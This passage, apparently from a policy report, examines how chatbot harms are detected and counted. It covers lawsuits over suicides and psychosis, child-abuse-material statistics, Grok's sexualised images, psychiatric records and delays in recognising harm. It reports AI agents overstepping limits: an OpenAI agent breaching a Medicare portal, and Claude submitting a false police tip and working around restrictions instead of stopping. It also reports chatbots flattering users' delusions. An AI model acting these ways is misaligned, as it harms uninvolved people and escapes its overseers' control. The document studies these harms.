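Some of the 2026 suits describe harms that the earlier ones did not. Michael Lines, who has bipolar disorder, sued in San Francisco over a suicide attempt that followed a manic episode. According to *OpenAI faces suit after bipolar user’s brush with death* (So, 2026), he alleges that ChatGPT used what he had told it about his diagnosis and medication to draw him further into the conversation. A tester who gives the chatbot no medical history would not find such a fault. Like several people in the donated chat logs, Lines began with ordinary questions about weightlifting and nutrition.

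In the Habib case, the conversations began with schoolwork and philosophy. Charbel Habib, an engineer in Lebanon, alleges that ChatGPT steered his 15-year-old son, Mathias, towards the idea that life was suffering. He told reporters that the words "eudaimonia" (the ancient Greek idea of a good life) and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three sessions. A filter for self-harm terms would flag neither word. The family's lawyers say in a press release from Tech Justice Law (2026) that Mathias had no history of mental health problems, but neither OpenAI nor a court has confirmed their account.

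Mathias began expressing suicidal thoughts in late March 2026, according to the complaint, and died in April. OpenAI had retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February, so at least his last conversations must have been with a newer model. If the allegations are true, the problem continued after GPT-4o was retired.

Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who sued on the same day as Habib, allege that months of conversation led to psychosis. Hill wanted to communicate with a dead loved one, and Works wanted a reliable source of information. The parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that prevented her seizures, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. They argue that the chatbot was in effect practising medicine without a licence. Like Dan's invented case, theirs concerns ordinary-looking health advice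 rather than a delusion or an emotional attachment.

OpenAI uses a different defence when a user harms someone else. A woman sued the company over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's reply that it could not have known about his plans to attack and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented it. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs have a stronger case on what OpenAI could have known, because its staff had reviewed and banned that shooter's account.

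### What regulators have asked companies

Regulators can demand information without waiting for an injured person to sue. In September 2025 the FTC sent orders to seven companies that offer chatbots as companions: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they test for harm to children before and after release, how they approve characters, how they make money from users' attention, and what they do with the contents of conversations. The FTC can use such orders to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

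These are the questions that outside researchers most need answered, but the companies send their answers to the FTC, which can't publish trade secrets or confidential business information. Its reports can also take years. It sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its findings in September 2024. A chatbot company might replace its main model several times in that time.

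In December 2025, 42 state and territorial attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They asked the companies to let independent auditors publish findings without company approval, to set public deadlines for responding to harmful outputs, and to notify users who had received them. They treated sycophancy and delusions as a category of harm that companies should track much as they track security breaches. But if a company relied on a classifier to identify the users to notify, many of the notices could go to the wrong people because of false positives.

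Officials can usually compel answers through a formal investigation, but not through a letter. In October 2026, 42 states led by New York were investigating OpenAI over product safety and privacy, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Investigators usually keep the documents they collect confidential unless they sue.

### State suits against OpenAI

In June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, accusing it of releasing ChatGPT despite knowing of significant safety risks. On October 14 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the eight states shared lawyers and that their complaints had large identical passages, so the suits shouldn't count as eight independent findings of the same harm.

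The states allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and helps people plan violence. They also object to poor tax advice, damage to critical thinking and the collection of children's data without proper consent. Iowa adds a claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Much of the evidence that Bernard and Hendrix describe was already public, including warnings from whistleblowers and OpenAI's own admissions about its agents. So far, the suits contain more known evidence than new data.

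State lawsuits against OpenAI rest mainly on consumer protection laws, which forbid companies from misleading the public about their products. New Mexico used this approach against Meta and won $375 million from a jury, to which a judge added $567 million. A state may be able to win by showing that OpenAI misrepresented ChatGPT's safety, without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death. Such a verdict would reveal a lot about what OpenAI knew and told the public, but much less about how often ChatGPT harms people.

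The states want financial penalties and changes to ChatGPT. They also want courts to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure those models share human values. OpenAI replied that it already has parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users that many competitors lack, and that rules should apply to the whole industry. It will probably also argue, as Meta did, that the people harmed were in crisis long before they used its product.

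### Which cases reach court

Lawsuits over-represent severe harms to people whom a jury will sympathise with. The psychiatrists Frances and Pierre (2026) counted at least 10 known suits against OpenAI and Character Technologies by the end of 2025, and seven of the ten people harmed had died by suicide. Among the nearly 50 crises that the Times had found by November 2025, three people had died. The difference suggests that lawyers select strongly for deaths.

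US injury lawyers often work for a share of the winnings, commonly about a third. Suppose a case costs a law firm $500,000 to prepare. A death claim worth $6 million with a 40% chance of success would bring the firm $800,000 in fees on average. If Dan's fainting were worth $60,000, the firm would get at most $20,000, so it would turn him down even if his evidence were perfect. Thousands of people could suffer the same moderate harm without one of them finding a lawyer, unless they could sue as a group.

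Jurors in a civil case decide whether a claim is more likely true than not, so a verdict for the Raines would mean they thought ChatGPT probably contributed to Adam's death. It would not show how many other users were at risk.

### Secrecy and the incentive not to look

Families who settle are paid sooner and avoid a trial, but a settlement can end discovery before the public sees any of the documents. The parties can agree to release them anyway. Minnesota's 1998 settlement with the tobacco companies required them to open millions of pages of internal records, which researchers still use. A family that needs the money has little power to insist on such a term, but the states suing OpenAI have more and could make publication a condition of any settlement.

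The prospect of legal discovery may also discourage companies from studying harm. Chambers warns that defendants can face broad demands for design decisions, internal tests and risk assessments even if they eventually win. A memo that estimates how many users became delusional could help engineers fix the model, but the company's lawyers might prefer that nobody write it, because a plaintiff could use it to prove that the company knew about the harm.

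According to court filings that Reuters reported in November 2025, Meta ended a research project after people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed. A lawsuit made these details public, but another company could conclude that it is safer never to begin such a study.

Voluntary disclosure carries a similar risk. Lines's lawyers quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o's replies had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", and the eight states cite OpenAI's reports about its agents. US courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a later repair to prove earlier carelessness, so that companies aren't afraid to fix faults. Many courts don't extend that protection to the internal investigation that found the fault. If the law required companies to measure specified harms, they would have less incentive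 to avoid looking for them, because having no record would be illegal.

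## Harms seen first by hotlines, clinicians, police and other outsiders

A company could study every conversation on its servers and still miss some of the harm its models cause. For example, a boy might upload a classmate's holiday photo to an app, ask for a version without clothes and share the result at school. He gets what he wanted after one message. The girl's teachers, a hotline or the police will probably hear about the picture before the developer does.

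Developers also cannot see what happens to a model's output once the user copies it elsewhere. A chatbot company can see that someone asked for an affectionate message, but not that they sent it to 500 strangers as part of a romance scam.

If a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, people can run it on their own computers without sending the developer any data, so the developer has no logs of that use to search. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a UK organisation that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to get it removed, reports in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* that several open video models released in 2025 instantly became popular with offenders.

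In the UK, developers can't easily test before release whether a model will produce realistic images of child sexual abuse, because such images are illegal and a tester who got a model to produce one could be committing a crime. The UK government has announced plans to let designated bodies test models for this, but the IWF points out that companies have no legal duty to run such tests or share the results.

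### What US child-safety reports count

US companies that become aware of suspected child sexual abuse material on their services must report it to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). A useful report contains the file, details about the user and a possible location for the child or the offender. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports in 2025, including 1.5 million with some connection to generative AI, up from 67,000 in 2024 and 4,700 in 2023.

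The AI-related reports describe very different events, according to a breakdown in NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026):

| What the company reported | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Possible abuse material in Amazon's AI training data | 1.1 million |
| Abuse material in other companies' training data | Over 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse material | Over 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate it from uploaded images and text prompts | Over 30,000 |
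| Users altering abuse material with AI tools, without prompts | Over 145,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as grooming by chat | 3,000 |
| A connection to AI that the report did not explain | Over 133,000 |

Subtracting Amazon's 1.1 million reports from the total of 1.5 million leaves 400,000, but the rows below Amazon's add up to about 330,000. NCMEC does not explain the difference. It couldn't tell what part AI had played in about 40% of those 330,000 reports.

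### A million mistaken reports from Amazon

Amazon's reports came from scanning billions of files from the public web for known abuse images before training its models. Such scans compare hashes, which are digital fingerprints of files. Amazon set a loose threshold for a match to avoid missing anything, and the software flagged 1,098,047 files. Amazon later had people review them and found that 4,376 were abuse material. It retracted its reports of the other 99.6%, which were false positives.

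In July 2025 The New York Times reported 485,000 AI-related CyberTipline reports in half a year, under a headline about AI-generated abuse images flooding the internet. Amazon had filed 380,000 of them, none of which concerned AI-generated images. A press release for a US Senate bill repeated the claim, and the error stood until Bloomberg reporters questioned Amazon in January 2026. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* traces the mistake to the CyberTipline form, which had a single "Generative AI" checkbox. Companies ticked it for new AI images, for requests that users had typed and for old photographs in training data.

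Both organisations could have prevented this. NCMEC had known since at least February 2025 that companies used the checkbox differently. It told Pfefferkorn that Amazon's reports left out even the file and its hash, so its staff could not check what Amazon had found. The head of the CyberTipline said Amazon had provided "very little to almost no information", according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026). NCMEC is now redesigning its reporting system and noted better reports from Amazon in early 2026.

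Without the retracted reports, the 2025 total is about 400,000, which is six times the 2024 figure rather than 22 times. Even that comparison is uncertain, because Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports in 2024, and some of them may have come from the same kind of scan.

Pfefferkorn concluded in January that there were very few reports of AI-generated abuse material. NCMEC's breakdown, published two months later, makes the problem look larger: 182,000 reports involved users who possessed such material, generated it or tried to. Some of those attempts may have failed, so the number of reports isn't the number of new images.

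### Copies, repeats and missing details

Counts of files can mislead too, because many files are duplicates. Companies sent NCMEC 29.4 million images in 2025, of which fewer than half were unique, and 26.3 million videos, of which 28% were unique. Pictures of one child have turned up more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. With AI, an offender can also make hundreds of different images of the same child, and removing duplicate files would leave all of them in the count.

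Counting identified victims avoids both problems but is much harder. NCMEC knows of more than 275 identified victims of AI-generated abuse material since 2023, while it has labelled 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated.

The totals also depend on which companies look for offences. More than 2,000 companies have registered to report, but only about 300 submitted reports in 2025, and five of them supplied over three quarters of company reports. Some reports are of little use to the police because they lack the information needed to locate the offence. NCMEC names 12 companies, including Character Technologies and xAI, that left out this information in more than half of their reports, though it has since seen improvement from xAI.

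### What the UK's analysts find

IWF's figures are much smaller because its analysts assess the images themselves. They follow up reports from the public and search for material. In 2025 they recorded 491 reports containing realistic AI-generated abuse, up from 193 in 2024. Those reports led to 8,029 files (4,586 images and 3,443 videos). In 2024 they had found only 13 such videos.

*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports 6,310 such images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than the 4,512 in all of 2025. IWF's annual data give a slightly higher figure for 2025, but using it would barely change the increase.

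The IWF warns that its video total depends partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports. One newly discovered site could add hundreds of videos to a year's count. But a jump from 13 videos to 3,443 is hard to explain by searching alone, especially since open video models became widely available in the same year.

Other errors would make the totals too low. AI images once had a recognisably polished look, but many are now grainy and badly lit, like ordinary photographs. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) explains that analysts often recognise an image as artificial only because they know the real victim it depicts. If they don't know the child, they may count a generated image as a photograph. AI images made up 1% of the abuse images that IWF acted on in 2025, according to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, but the true share may be higher.

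Children in the UK can report explicit images of themselves to a service called Report Remove. In the first half of 2026, 420 of these reports involved images that the child believed someone had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* notes that some of the fakes may have been made with ordinary photo editing. The reports are good evidence of harm because children can recognise false pictures of themselves, but they reveal little about any particular AI system because a child can seldom tell which software was used.

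IWF's analysts have also found AI companion sites that offered sexual conversations with simulated children and generated illegal images alongside the chat. Few people would think to search for this kind of product. Members of the public had reached the sites by clicking on advertisements on mainstream social media.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

Offenders usually make such images in private, but Grok posted them publicly, so anyone could count them. The chatbot has its own account on X, which xAI owns. In late December 2025, users began replying to photos of women and children by asking Grok to undress them or put them in bikinis. Grok posted the results, often under the original photo. Interest surged on December 31, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Grok posted 4.4 million images over the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

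The people in the pictures objected on X, and outside researchers started counting the images within days. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that on December 31 the AI detection company Copyleaks found roughly one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute in the stream it was watching. Three larger studies followed. Bouchaud's *Grok Unleashed*, published for the research group AI Forensics, was an early one. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) describes the other two, by The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group.

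| Who measured | Images examined | Dates | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 20,000 | December 25 to January 1 | People in minimal clothing | 53% |
| The New York Times | 525,000 | January 1 to 7 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million in nine days |
| CCDH | 20,000 | December 29 to January 8 | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65%, or 3 million |

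Much of the disagreement comes from differing definitions. CCDH's count included anyone in underwear or swimwear. None of these percentages measures consent, so they may include pictures like Musk's, which the person shown was happy to share. In the newspaper's study, software did most of the sorting and reporters checked only a selection by hand.

CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample. Grok made about 4.6 million images in that period, so each image in the sample represents about 230, which gives an estimate of just over 23,000. With so few cases, the true figure could be between about 19,000 and 28,000 from sampling error alone. Mistakes in judging age from a picture would widen that range.

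Later accounts present this estimate as more certain than it is. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. But 23,000 was the middle of a range, and CCDH's category could include a child in a swimsuit, so some of the images may not meet the legal definition. Even a small fraction of that number, produced by a mainstream product in 11 days, would be a serious failure.

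These studies were possible only because Grok replied in public. Its separate app and website show images only to the user who requests them. IWF found sexual images of children aged 11 to 13 that people had apparently made with the app, but outsiders cannot estimate how many such images exist.

### How X and the regulators responded

On January 8, X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. The following week, X said it would stop the account from producing images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new limits did not apply to Grok's app or website.

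People had known about "nudifying" software for years, so the danger was foreseeable. The EU's Digital Services Act required X to assess risks to its users every year, but Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports mentioned Grok. In one of them, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Vergnolle also cites a Washington Post report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

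Regulators opened cases quickly. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, began investigating X on January 12. California's attorney general announced an investigation of xAI on January 14 (Bloomberg Law, *Musk’s xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images*, 2026). Canada's privacy commissioner, citing news reports, started a case on January 15 without waiting for a victim to complain (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA*, 2026). On January 23, 35 US attorneys general demanded further action from xAI. X had already introduced both of its restrictions by then, so public anger and the prospect of penalties probably did more than any ruling to prompt them.

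Finishing the cases has taken much longer. The Canadian commissioner found in June that Grok had violated privacy law, but he can't issue fines. IAPP's *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law* quotes him as saying that the alternative, going to court, is "lengthy" and "expensive". Ofcom decided in February that xAI, unlike X, was outside its jurisdiction in the case, according to Digital Policy Alert. The UK's Online Safety Act covers only some chatbots, such as those that let users share content with each other or search the web.

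Ofcom announced that its researchers would test X and Grok in February and March, using accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled, which gave it evidence that did not depend on X's records. In October it narrowed the case to illegal content and related complaints, and Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still listed the case as open. Vergnolle wrote in early December that the European Commission's investigation had not concluded either. An EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect that week, and she questions whether Europe needed a new rule more than enforcement of the old ones.

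Outside researchers may find the next such episode harder to measure. Marsh reports in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, into sexualised images on the site.

### Chatbot harms in psychiatric records

Clinicians examine the patient, ask relatives what happened and record whether the person recovers, which gives them information that a chat log leaves out. In a Danish study, Olsen and colleagues searched psychiatric patients' clinical notes for mentions of chatbots, then read the matching notes and found 38 patients whose chatbot use might have harmed them.

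A search like this can find a case only if the patient mentions the chatbot and the clinician writes it down. Suppose, hypothetically, that chatbots have made 1,000 patients worse. If clinicians ask 100 of them about chatbots, 50 tell the truth, and the notes mention it for 40 of those, the search will find 40 cases. If clinicians then read news about AI-related delusions and ask 300 of the patients instead, the search will find 120 cases at the same rates, although the harm has not changed. A rising count in medical records could therefore reflect greater awareness.

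The notes can't establish the cause either. A person who is becoming manic may sleep less, talk more and spend all night with a chatbot, so the illness may be causing the chatbot use. Reading the notes still helps, because a clinician may have recorded whether the illness or the chatbot use came first. But the clinician often relies on the patient's memory and may never see the conversation.

The more recent search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center counted only cases of worsened psychosis. This narrower definition makes each of its 28 cases more convincing but excludes people whose chatbot use led to other harms, such as self-harm without psychosis.

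Both studies also miss anyone who never reaches a psychiatrist. Dan, in the invented case, would go to an emergency department, where staff would note his diabetes and skipped meals. Clinics could get better figures by asking every new patient the same question about chatbots and recording the answer in the same part of each record. Researchers would then know how many patients had been asked, and could compare chatbot users who got worse with those who didn't.

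### AI agents on other people's systems

In 2026 AI agents harmed or troubled organisations that had not chosen to use them. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not hear about it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

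In July Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune.

The Philadelphia tip was one of several incidents that Anthropic described in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). Claude had acted on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, while Anthropic was testing it or using it internally. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact to be minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

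A study of customers' conversations would not have found these incidents, because no customer was involved. The police had the tip but no reason to connect it with Claude, and Anthropic didn't look at the relevant part of its record of Claude's actions for two months. If someone had taken a false tip seriously, it could have wasted detectives' time or brought suspicion on an innocent person before either organisation understood what had happened.

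Agents could make such cases easier to trace by identifying themselves and giving a contact address whenever they submit a form. This would help with agents that stray by accident, but not with those that hide their identity or enter a system by a route that requires no identification.

### How outsiders' findings reach developers

Child-safety hotlines have the most developed channels for reporting what they find. NCMEC sent more than 172,000 notices about abuse images and related content in 2025, and platforms took an average of 2.6 days to remove the images and videos. Amazon received 676 notices from hotlines around the world and confirmed abuse material in 595 of them.

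These notices go to the company that hosts the file, which is often not the company whose model produced it. The host can delete the file, but the developer may never learn that its safeguards failed. Amazon's image models add an invisible watermark to every image they produce, so an investigator can check whether an image came from one of those models. But someone who runs an open model at home can often leave out such a watermark.

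NCMEC also gives 78 companies a list of more than 12.1 million hashes to help them recognise known abuse images. Its staff review each file at least three times before adding its hash. The list works well against old photographs that people keep sharing, but a newly generated image has no entry until someone finds and reports it, and the offender may have made many more by then.

Clinicians have a system for reporting harms from drugs but no comparable one for chatbots. A psychiatrist who suspects that a chatbot has harmed a patient can use the company's ordinary complaint form, write up the case for a journal or talk to a reporter. The company may be unable to find the conversation unless the patient agrees to be identified.

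People who receive a strange tip or have their website broken into may not know that an AI system was responsible, or whose system it was. In the Medicare and Philadelphia cases, the people affected depended on the developer to tell them.

Even a perfect report about an open model may come too late, because the developer can't recall the copies people have already downloaded, even if it trains the next version to refuse the harmful request.

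## The delay between first signals and a recognised category of harm

Recognition delay is the time between a harm's first appearance in use and its acceptance as a category of harm. A harm usually has several reasonable start dates, and the choice between them can change the measured delay by years. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it would routinely test how new models handle emergencies such as psychosis. That was seven months after its leaders received strange emails from users, 26 months after a psychiatrist published a warning, and 46 months after the earliest well-known case.

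### Six dates in the history of a harm

To measure the delay, someone has to establish when these things happened:

1. The first known case, meaning the earliest harmed person anyone has identified so far.
2. The first warning or report from outside the company.
3. The developer's awareness, when staff learn of the problem.
4. Public acknowledgement by a developer.
5. Routine testing, when a developer checks for the harm before releases.
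6. Entry into law or a standard list of AI risks.

The table gives these dates for four harms, as far as public evidence goes.

| | Emotional reliance | Sycophancy | AI-related delusions | Sexual deepfakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First known case | 2020–21, Replika users | None identified | December 2021, Windsor Castle intruder | 2017, celebrities |
| Outside warning or report | 2020–21, users' forum posts | 2021, a researcher | August 2023, a psychiatrist | December 2017, a news site |
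| Developer aware | 2020–21, OpenAI staff | By 2022, Anthropic | March 2025, OpenAI's leaders | By June 2019, DeepNude's maker |
| Public acknowledgement | August 2024, OpenAI | April 2025, OpenAI | August 2025, OpenAI | June 2019, DeepNude's maker |
| Routine testing | October 2025, OpenAI | After April 2025, OpenAI | October 2025, OpenAI | No common date |
| Law or standard list | August 2024, MIT AI Risk Repository | December 2025, attorneys general's letter (not a law) | December 2025, the same letter | 2019, Virginia (sharing); December 2026, EU (tools) |

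These events don't always happen in the same order. The MIT list included emotional dependence on AI, under the heading of overreliance, 14 months before OpenAI announced its tests for it. Companies also adopt tests at different times. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had a test for sycophancy in 2022, about three years before OpenAI added one to its launch checks.

With sexual deepfakes, by contrast, outsiders recognised the harm almost immediately. In late 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" posted pornographic videos with celebrities' faces added, and the technology site Motherboard reported on them in December. In June 2019 the maker of DeepNude, an app that produced fake nude pictures of women, withdrew it within days of press coverage because people were too likely to misuse it. Virginia outlawed sharing such fakes the same year.

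An EU ban on the tools themselves did not apply until December 2, 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the ban covers systems designed to make such images, as well as other systems that lack reasonable safeguards if these images are a reasonably foreseeable result. The ban took effect nine years after the first report. Hardly anyone doubted that the victims had been harmed, so better detection would have done little to shorten the delay.

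### Why the first date keeps moving back

On Christmas Day 2021, 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a Replika companion chatbot, and when he told it he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. Prosecutors described the messages in court in July 2023, and the judge later concluded that Chail had been psychotic. At the time, few people saw the case as part of a wider problem with chatbots.

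A month after that hearing, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard warned in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that chatbots might feed delusions in people prone to them. According to PsyPost, there were no verified cases at the time. Chail's case looks like an example only in hindsight, and some researchers might still exclude it because he had other serious problems.

Patients can also come to see their own illness as a possible case of AI-related harm. In 2025 a Danish student with no history of mental illness became manic after weeks of intense ChatGPT use. He believed he belonged to a secret resistance movement that could protect Europe from US tariffs by predicting the stock market. He mentioned ChatGPT at the emergency department, but staff did not ask more about it. About six months after leaving hospital, he read a newspaper article about AI-related delusions whose author had searched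 for Danish cases and found none. He contacted the journalist, and his psychiatrist then read the full chat log. His doctors published the case in August 2026, more than a year after he became ill.

The start date also depends on how broadly people define the harm. If any emotional attachment to a chatbot counts, emotional reliance goes back to ELIZA, a simple program from 1966. Its creator's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

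Court cases can change estimates of when a developer became aware of a harm. Katz (2026), in *OpenAI’s Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an ‘Existential Threat’*, describes newly unsealed evidence that OpenAI and Microsoft employees had privately warned that their products could replace journalism.

Old cases lengthen the measured delay, but leaving out harms that nobody has recognised yet shortens it, because those harms tend to have the longest delays. Suppose ten new harms appear in 2023, and people recognise five of them after one year and the other five after six years. An analyst working in 2026 knows only about the first five and calculates an average delay of one year, when the true average is 3.5 years.

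### What OpenAI's staff knew in 2020 and 2021

Two years before ChatGPT existed, OpenAI let outside programmers build products on its language model. One customer was Replika, whose head of AI at the time, Artem Rodichev, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that many users fell in love with their AI companions.

Use of Replika boomed during the pandemic, and OpenAI's safety and policy researchers began to look at it more closely. Steven Adler, who did safety and policy research at the company, recalled that when the app started charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal tendencies.

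Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how the model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. It sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Staff then argued in memos and on Slack about companionship and emotional manipulation. Krueger and some colleagues thought it was risky to let Replika use the model, while others thought adults should be free to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for "adult content".

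That rule covered sexual content, so a companion app could have complied by leaving out erotic messages and still made its users just as dependent. The rule also applied to outside developers, so it gave nobody at OpenAI a reason to measure users' attachment to the company's own chatbot, which came out in late 2022. OpenAI did not study that attachment until 2024.

### Three explanations for the delay

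In early 2025 OpenAI's investigators were still looking for fraud, influence operations and child exploitation, not for users in distress. This helps explain why the company didn't know how many disturbing conversations were taking place that spring, but not the delay in earlier years, because some staff had known about emotional dependence since 2020.

**Growth metrics.** In early 2023 Nick Turley, later the head of ChatGPT, had an audience measurement company track how often people used the chatbot each hour, day, week and month. He said this was controversial because colleagues who were used to judging research demonstrations asked why it mattered whether people used the product. The metrics help explain April 2025, when OpenAI gave more weight to good ratings and return visits than to testers' doubts about a sycophantic update. They can't explain why OpenAI had no test for emotional reliance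 in 2021 or 2022, before the tracking began.

OpenAI says it aims for "healthy engagement" and treats return visits as evidence that ChatGPT is useful, but users who are becoming delusional also return.

OpenAI's standard safety tests already covered suicide and self-harm. After the April update, the company acknowledged that its release process did not include similar tests for emotional reliance or sycophancy, although its published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy. It seems no one had the job of measuring either problem and stopping a release because of it.

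None of the employees quoted by Hill and Valentino-DeVries describes the cause in quite these terms, but the lack of a category fits the whole period from 2020 to 2025, while the other two explanations each fit only part of it. It would also have made the other two problems worse, because investigators had nothing to search for and there was no number to weigh against the growth figures.

A company can recognise a category of harm without looking for it among its users. OpenAI had tests for suicide and self-harm in early 2025, but its investigators weren't looking for users at risk. Testing a model before release is a separate job from looking for affected users afterward.

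Technical difficulty is a weak excuse for the delay in recognising sycophancy, since Anthropic had a test for it in 2022. But the test didn't eliminate the problem, and Anthropic's own researchers still found Claude endorsing users' delusions in conversations from December 2025.

### How recognition changed OpenAI's work

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the emails of March 2025 put the behaviour "on our radar". In June, Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, gave a talk to colleagues about protecting vulnerable users. Afterwards, employees offered him help, and some described the difficult experiences of relatives or friends. A company's staff may know of cases that its monitoring has missed, and asking them takes very little effort.

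OpenAI's October 2025 post describes a five-step process for such harms. Staff define the problem, begin to measure it, check their definitions with outside experts, change the model or product, and measure again. The process begins with a definition, so it can't help with a harm that no one has yet described. The company started with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common emergencies and their symptoms tend to be severe.

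The harm that OpenAI's staff had known about longest persisted after these changes. The MIT lab that had worked with OpenAI on its earlier study found that GPT-5 handled simulated mental health crises much better but still faltered when users described feeling addicted to chatbots. In October 2025 OpenAI planned to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT, reversing its policy from the Replika period. It said it would ask a new council of experts how this might affect users' wellbeing.

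### Foreseen harms and false alarms

Krueger, who has since left OpenAI, said that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky, and that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Her view is stronger evidence than a general worry because she had run a test in 2020 or 2021 and seen dangerous answers.

However, her warning was only that a chatbot might harm vulnerable users. She did not predict that one would persuade an accountant he lived in a simulation. The colleagues who disagreed with her argued that adults should make their own choices, so more evidence of harm might not have changed their minds.

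The opposing view is that most early anecdotes are false alarms, and that people later remember only the ones that proved correct. In the 1980s, for example, campaigners blamed the game Dungeons & Dragons for teenage suicides, but later research found no causal link. A company that restricted its product after every alarming story would often take useful features away from many people for no benefit.

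Researchers who take AI-related delusions seriously are cautious about the cause. In Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, Østergaard describes his first concern as a "gut feeling" that came from trying chatbots himself. He is now fairly certain that they can cause delusions, but calls his opinion "quite uninteresting" until someone tests it. He wants clinical case reports, interviews with patients, and experiments that measure volunteers' thoughts, mood and brain activity while they use a chatbot. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”* uses "AI psychosis" only as a descriptive label and makes no causal claims.

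In a Healthcare in Europe article, Østergaard attributes part of the rise in cases in Danish patient records to greater awareness among staff, but he thinks the records show only the "tip of the iceberg".

How many false alarms a company should tolerate depends on how it responds to each warning. Suppose it receives 100 plausible warnings a year, of which five are right. If it withdraws a feature every time, it will be wrong 95 times. If it instead has two people spend a week checking each warning, the work will take 200 person-weeks, which would occupy four to five full-time employees for the year. A large AI company can easily afford that. The high rate of false alarms is therefore a good reason not to act drastically on an anecdote, but the company should still investigate it.

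Østergaard's 2023 warning would have been especially easy to check. His invented examples included a user who believes that a foreign intelligence agency is spying on them through the chatbot and another who thinks they have devised a plan to save the planet's climate. In an afternoon, a tester could have played both users in long conversations and seen whether the model agreed with them. The test would not have shown whether chatbots make anyone ill.

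### What incident databases can speed up

Public databases are meant to help people notice that separate events are related. The AI Incident Database, which relies on submissions, holds more than 1,600 reports, according to Rowe and colleagues. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses language models to find incidents in international news, lists more than 17,000. The difference mainly reflects how the two collect cases.

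Neither database could have recorded the emails Altman received in March 2025, because the emails were private. A database that depends on published reports can't shorten the delay before the first report is published, but it can help afterwards, for example by showing that users of competing chatbots have had similar experiences.

An editor still has to notice that cases are similar. If one editor files the Windsor Castle case under attempted violence and another files a later case of delusion under medical advice, a search of either category will miss the other case. Editors would do better to record what happened in some detail, including how long the person used the chatbot and whether it agreed with them, so that others can sort the cases again when a new category appears.

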